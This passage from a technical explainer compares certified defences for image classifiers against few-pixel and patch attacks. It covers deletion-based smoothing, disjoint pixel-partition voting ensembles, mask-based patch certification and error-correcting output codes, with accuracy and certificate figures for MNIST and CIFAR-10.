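Deleting the unselected pixels works better than replacing them with noise because the network can tell which pixels are real. Lee and colleagues used a similar method but filled in the unselected pixels with random values. Their median certificates were 4 pixels on MNIST and a single colour value on ImageNet, compared with 8 pixels and 16 whole pixels for deletion. Levine and Feizi estimate that, for equal protection of an ImageNet photograph, the version with blanks gives the network about 116,000 bits of information about the original, and the noisy version about 51,000. The estimate assumes that all images are equally likely, which isn't true of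 real photographs.

### Giving each pixel a single vote

In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) replaced the random subsets with fixed ones that don't overlap. They divide the pixels among many small networks, each of which trains and votes only on its own share. Changing one pixel can then change at most one vote, which reduces the winner's lead by at most two. If "horse" leads by 27 votes, no change to 13 pixels can alter the label. This guarantee involves no sampling and also covers an attacker who tampers with the same pixels throughout the training images.

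For their best CIFAR-10 certificates, Hammoudeh and Lowd used 115 networks, so each received only about nine of the 1,024 pixels. Spacing each network's pixels at regular intervals across the image certified up to 15.6 percentage points more images than dividing the pixels at random. Adding a run-off between the two leading classes raised the median certificate from 11 pixels to 13 on CIFAR-10 and from 9 to 12 on MNIST. In the run-off, every network votes for whichever of the two classes it scores higher, so networks that first voted for another class also help decide the result.

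| Data | Method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random subsets, with a later and tighter proof | 64.7% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Separate shares | 75.0% | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Separate shares, more networks | 62.4% | 13 |
| MNIST | Random subsets, with a later and tighter proof | 93.1% | 10 |
| MNIST | Separate shares | 96.1% | 10 |
| MNIST | Separate shares, more networks | 87.2% | 12 |

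Pal and colleagues point out that a median is only one point on a curve. The method with separate shares still certifies 41.6% of CIFAR-10 images when attackers can change 24 pixels.

The certificates of 12 pixels on MNIST and 39 coordinates on CIFAR-10 hold whatever values the attacker uses, and both exceed the predicted 11. A vote jumps from one answer to another, so such an ensemble is not piecewise linear in the forecast's sense, but a ReLU network could imitate it almost exactly. For each class in each small network, it would subtract the highest other score from the class's score, multiply the result by a large number and clip it to between 0 and 1. This gives 1 for the winner and 0 for the other classes, except when the scores are nearly tied. Adding these values over all the small networks gives ten class scores, and changing one pixel can alter the gap between any two of them by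 at most 2. Such a network would keep both properties in the forecast and still have certificates like those from a simple vote.

Defenders can prove more if they know that the changed pixels are next to each other. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) deals with patches that cover 2.4% of a photograph. Its underlying method, PatchCleanser, covers parts of the image with masks placed so that at least one hides the whole patch. If the network gives the right label under every mask and every pair of masks, no such patch can change the answer. With 36 masks, this check requires running the network 666 times per image.

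Ordinarily trained networks often fail on masked images, so the method certified 1.7% of the signs for one network and 4.8% for another. Training on masked images raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.6 and 2.4 points. The proof doesn't cover changes to scattered pixels.

### More outputs and error-correcting codes

If an attacker needs about m coordinates to control m outputs, a defender might try giving the network more outputs. Error-correcting output codes do this without adding classes. Each class has a codeword, for example a string of 64 ones and zeros. The signs of the network's 64 outputs form another such string, and the predicted class is the one whose codeword differs from it in the fewest places. If any two codewords differ in 32 places, up to 15 outputs can be wrong without changing the label.

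By the 2019 argument, copying all 64 outputs of another image would take changes to about 65 coordinates. An attacker who only wants a certain label needs to change far fewer. Suppose the outputs are linear functions of the pixels with random weights, and pixels may take any value. If the attacker raises one pixel far enough, each output takes the sign of its weight on that pixel. These signs form a random string, which is about equally likely to be closest to any of the ten codewords. About a tenth of the 1,568 ways to raise or lower one pixel therefore give the desired label. The fraction is the same for an ordinary linear classifier with ten outputs, so the 54 extra outputs add no protection in this case.

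The code fails here because one pixel disturbs all 64 outputs, and error correction relies on most of them staying intact. The ensemble of Hammoudeh and Lowd avoids this problem because it works like a simple code that repeats the same message 115 times, and each pixel can corrupt only one copy.

Verma and Swami proposed output codes as a defence in 2019, and Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke it a year later with an attack designed for it. That attack changed every pixel slightly, so it doesn't show how output codes affect the number of pixels an attacker needs to change. A direct test would be to train one network design on the same ten classes with 10, 30 and 100 outputs, then measure how many legal pixel changes a targeted attack requires.

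### Which changes address the cause

Adding layers or outputs still lets every pixel influence every class score, so there is no reason to expect either change to stop few-pixel attacks. Clipping, evenly spread weights and separate votes all limit the influence of a single pixel. The certificates show that such limits work even when the network is still piecewise linear and has the same number of classes. Sparse adversarial training probably has a similar effect, but without a guarantee.

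Limiting each pixel's influence does not protect against small changes to every pixel. An attacker who moves every pixel by 8/255 changes the input to all 115 small networks, and the certificate for 13 pixels no longer applies. Slope limits address this kind of attack by reducing the gradient relative to the gaps between scores, but most of the sensitivity can still come from a few pixels.

A defender could combine the two. Suppose the winning class leads by 27 votes, and a slope limit guarantees that no Euclidean change shorter than 0.2 alters any network's vote. An attacker then has to change at least 14 votes. Because the networks share no pixels, the squared distances add up to at least 14 × 0.04 = 0.56, a total distance of about 0.75. The classifier would withstand both any change to 13 pixels and any Euclidean change shorter than about 0.75. But the version with 13-pixel certificates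 already classifies only 62.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, and a slope limit on networks that receive nine pixels each would probably lower that further.
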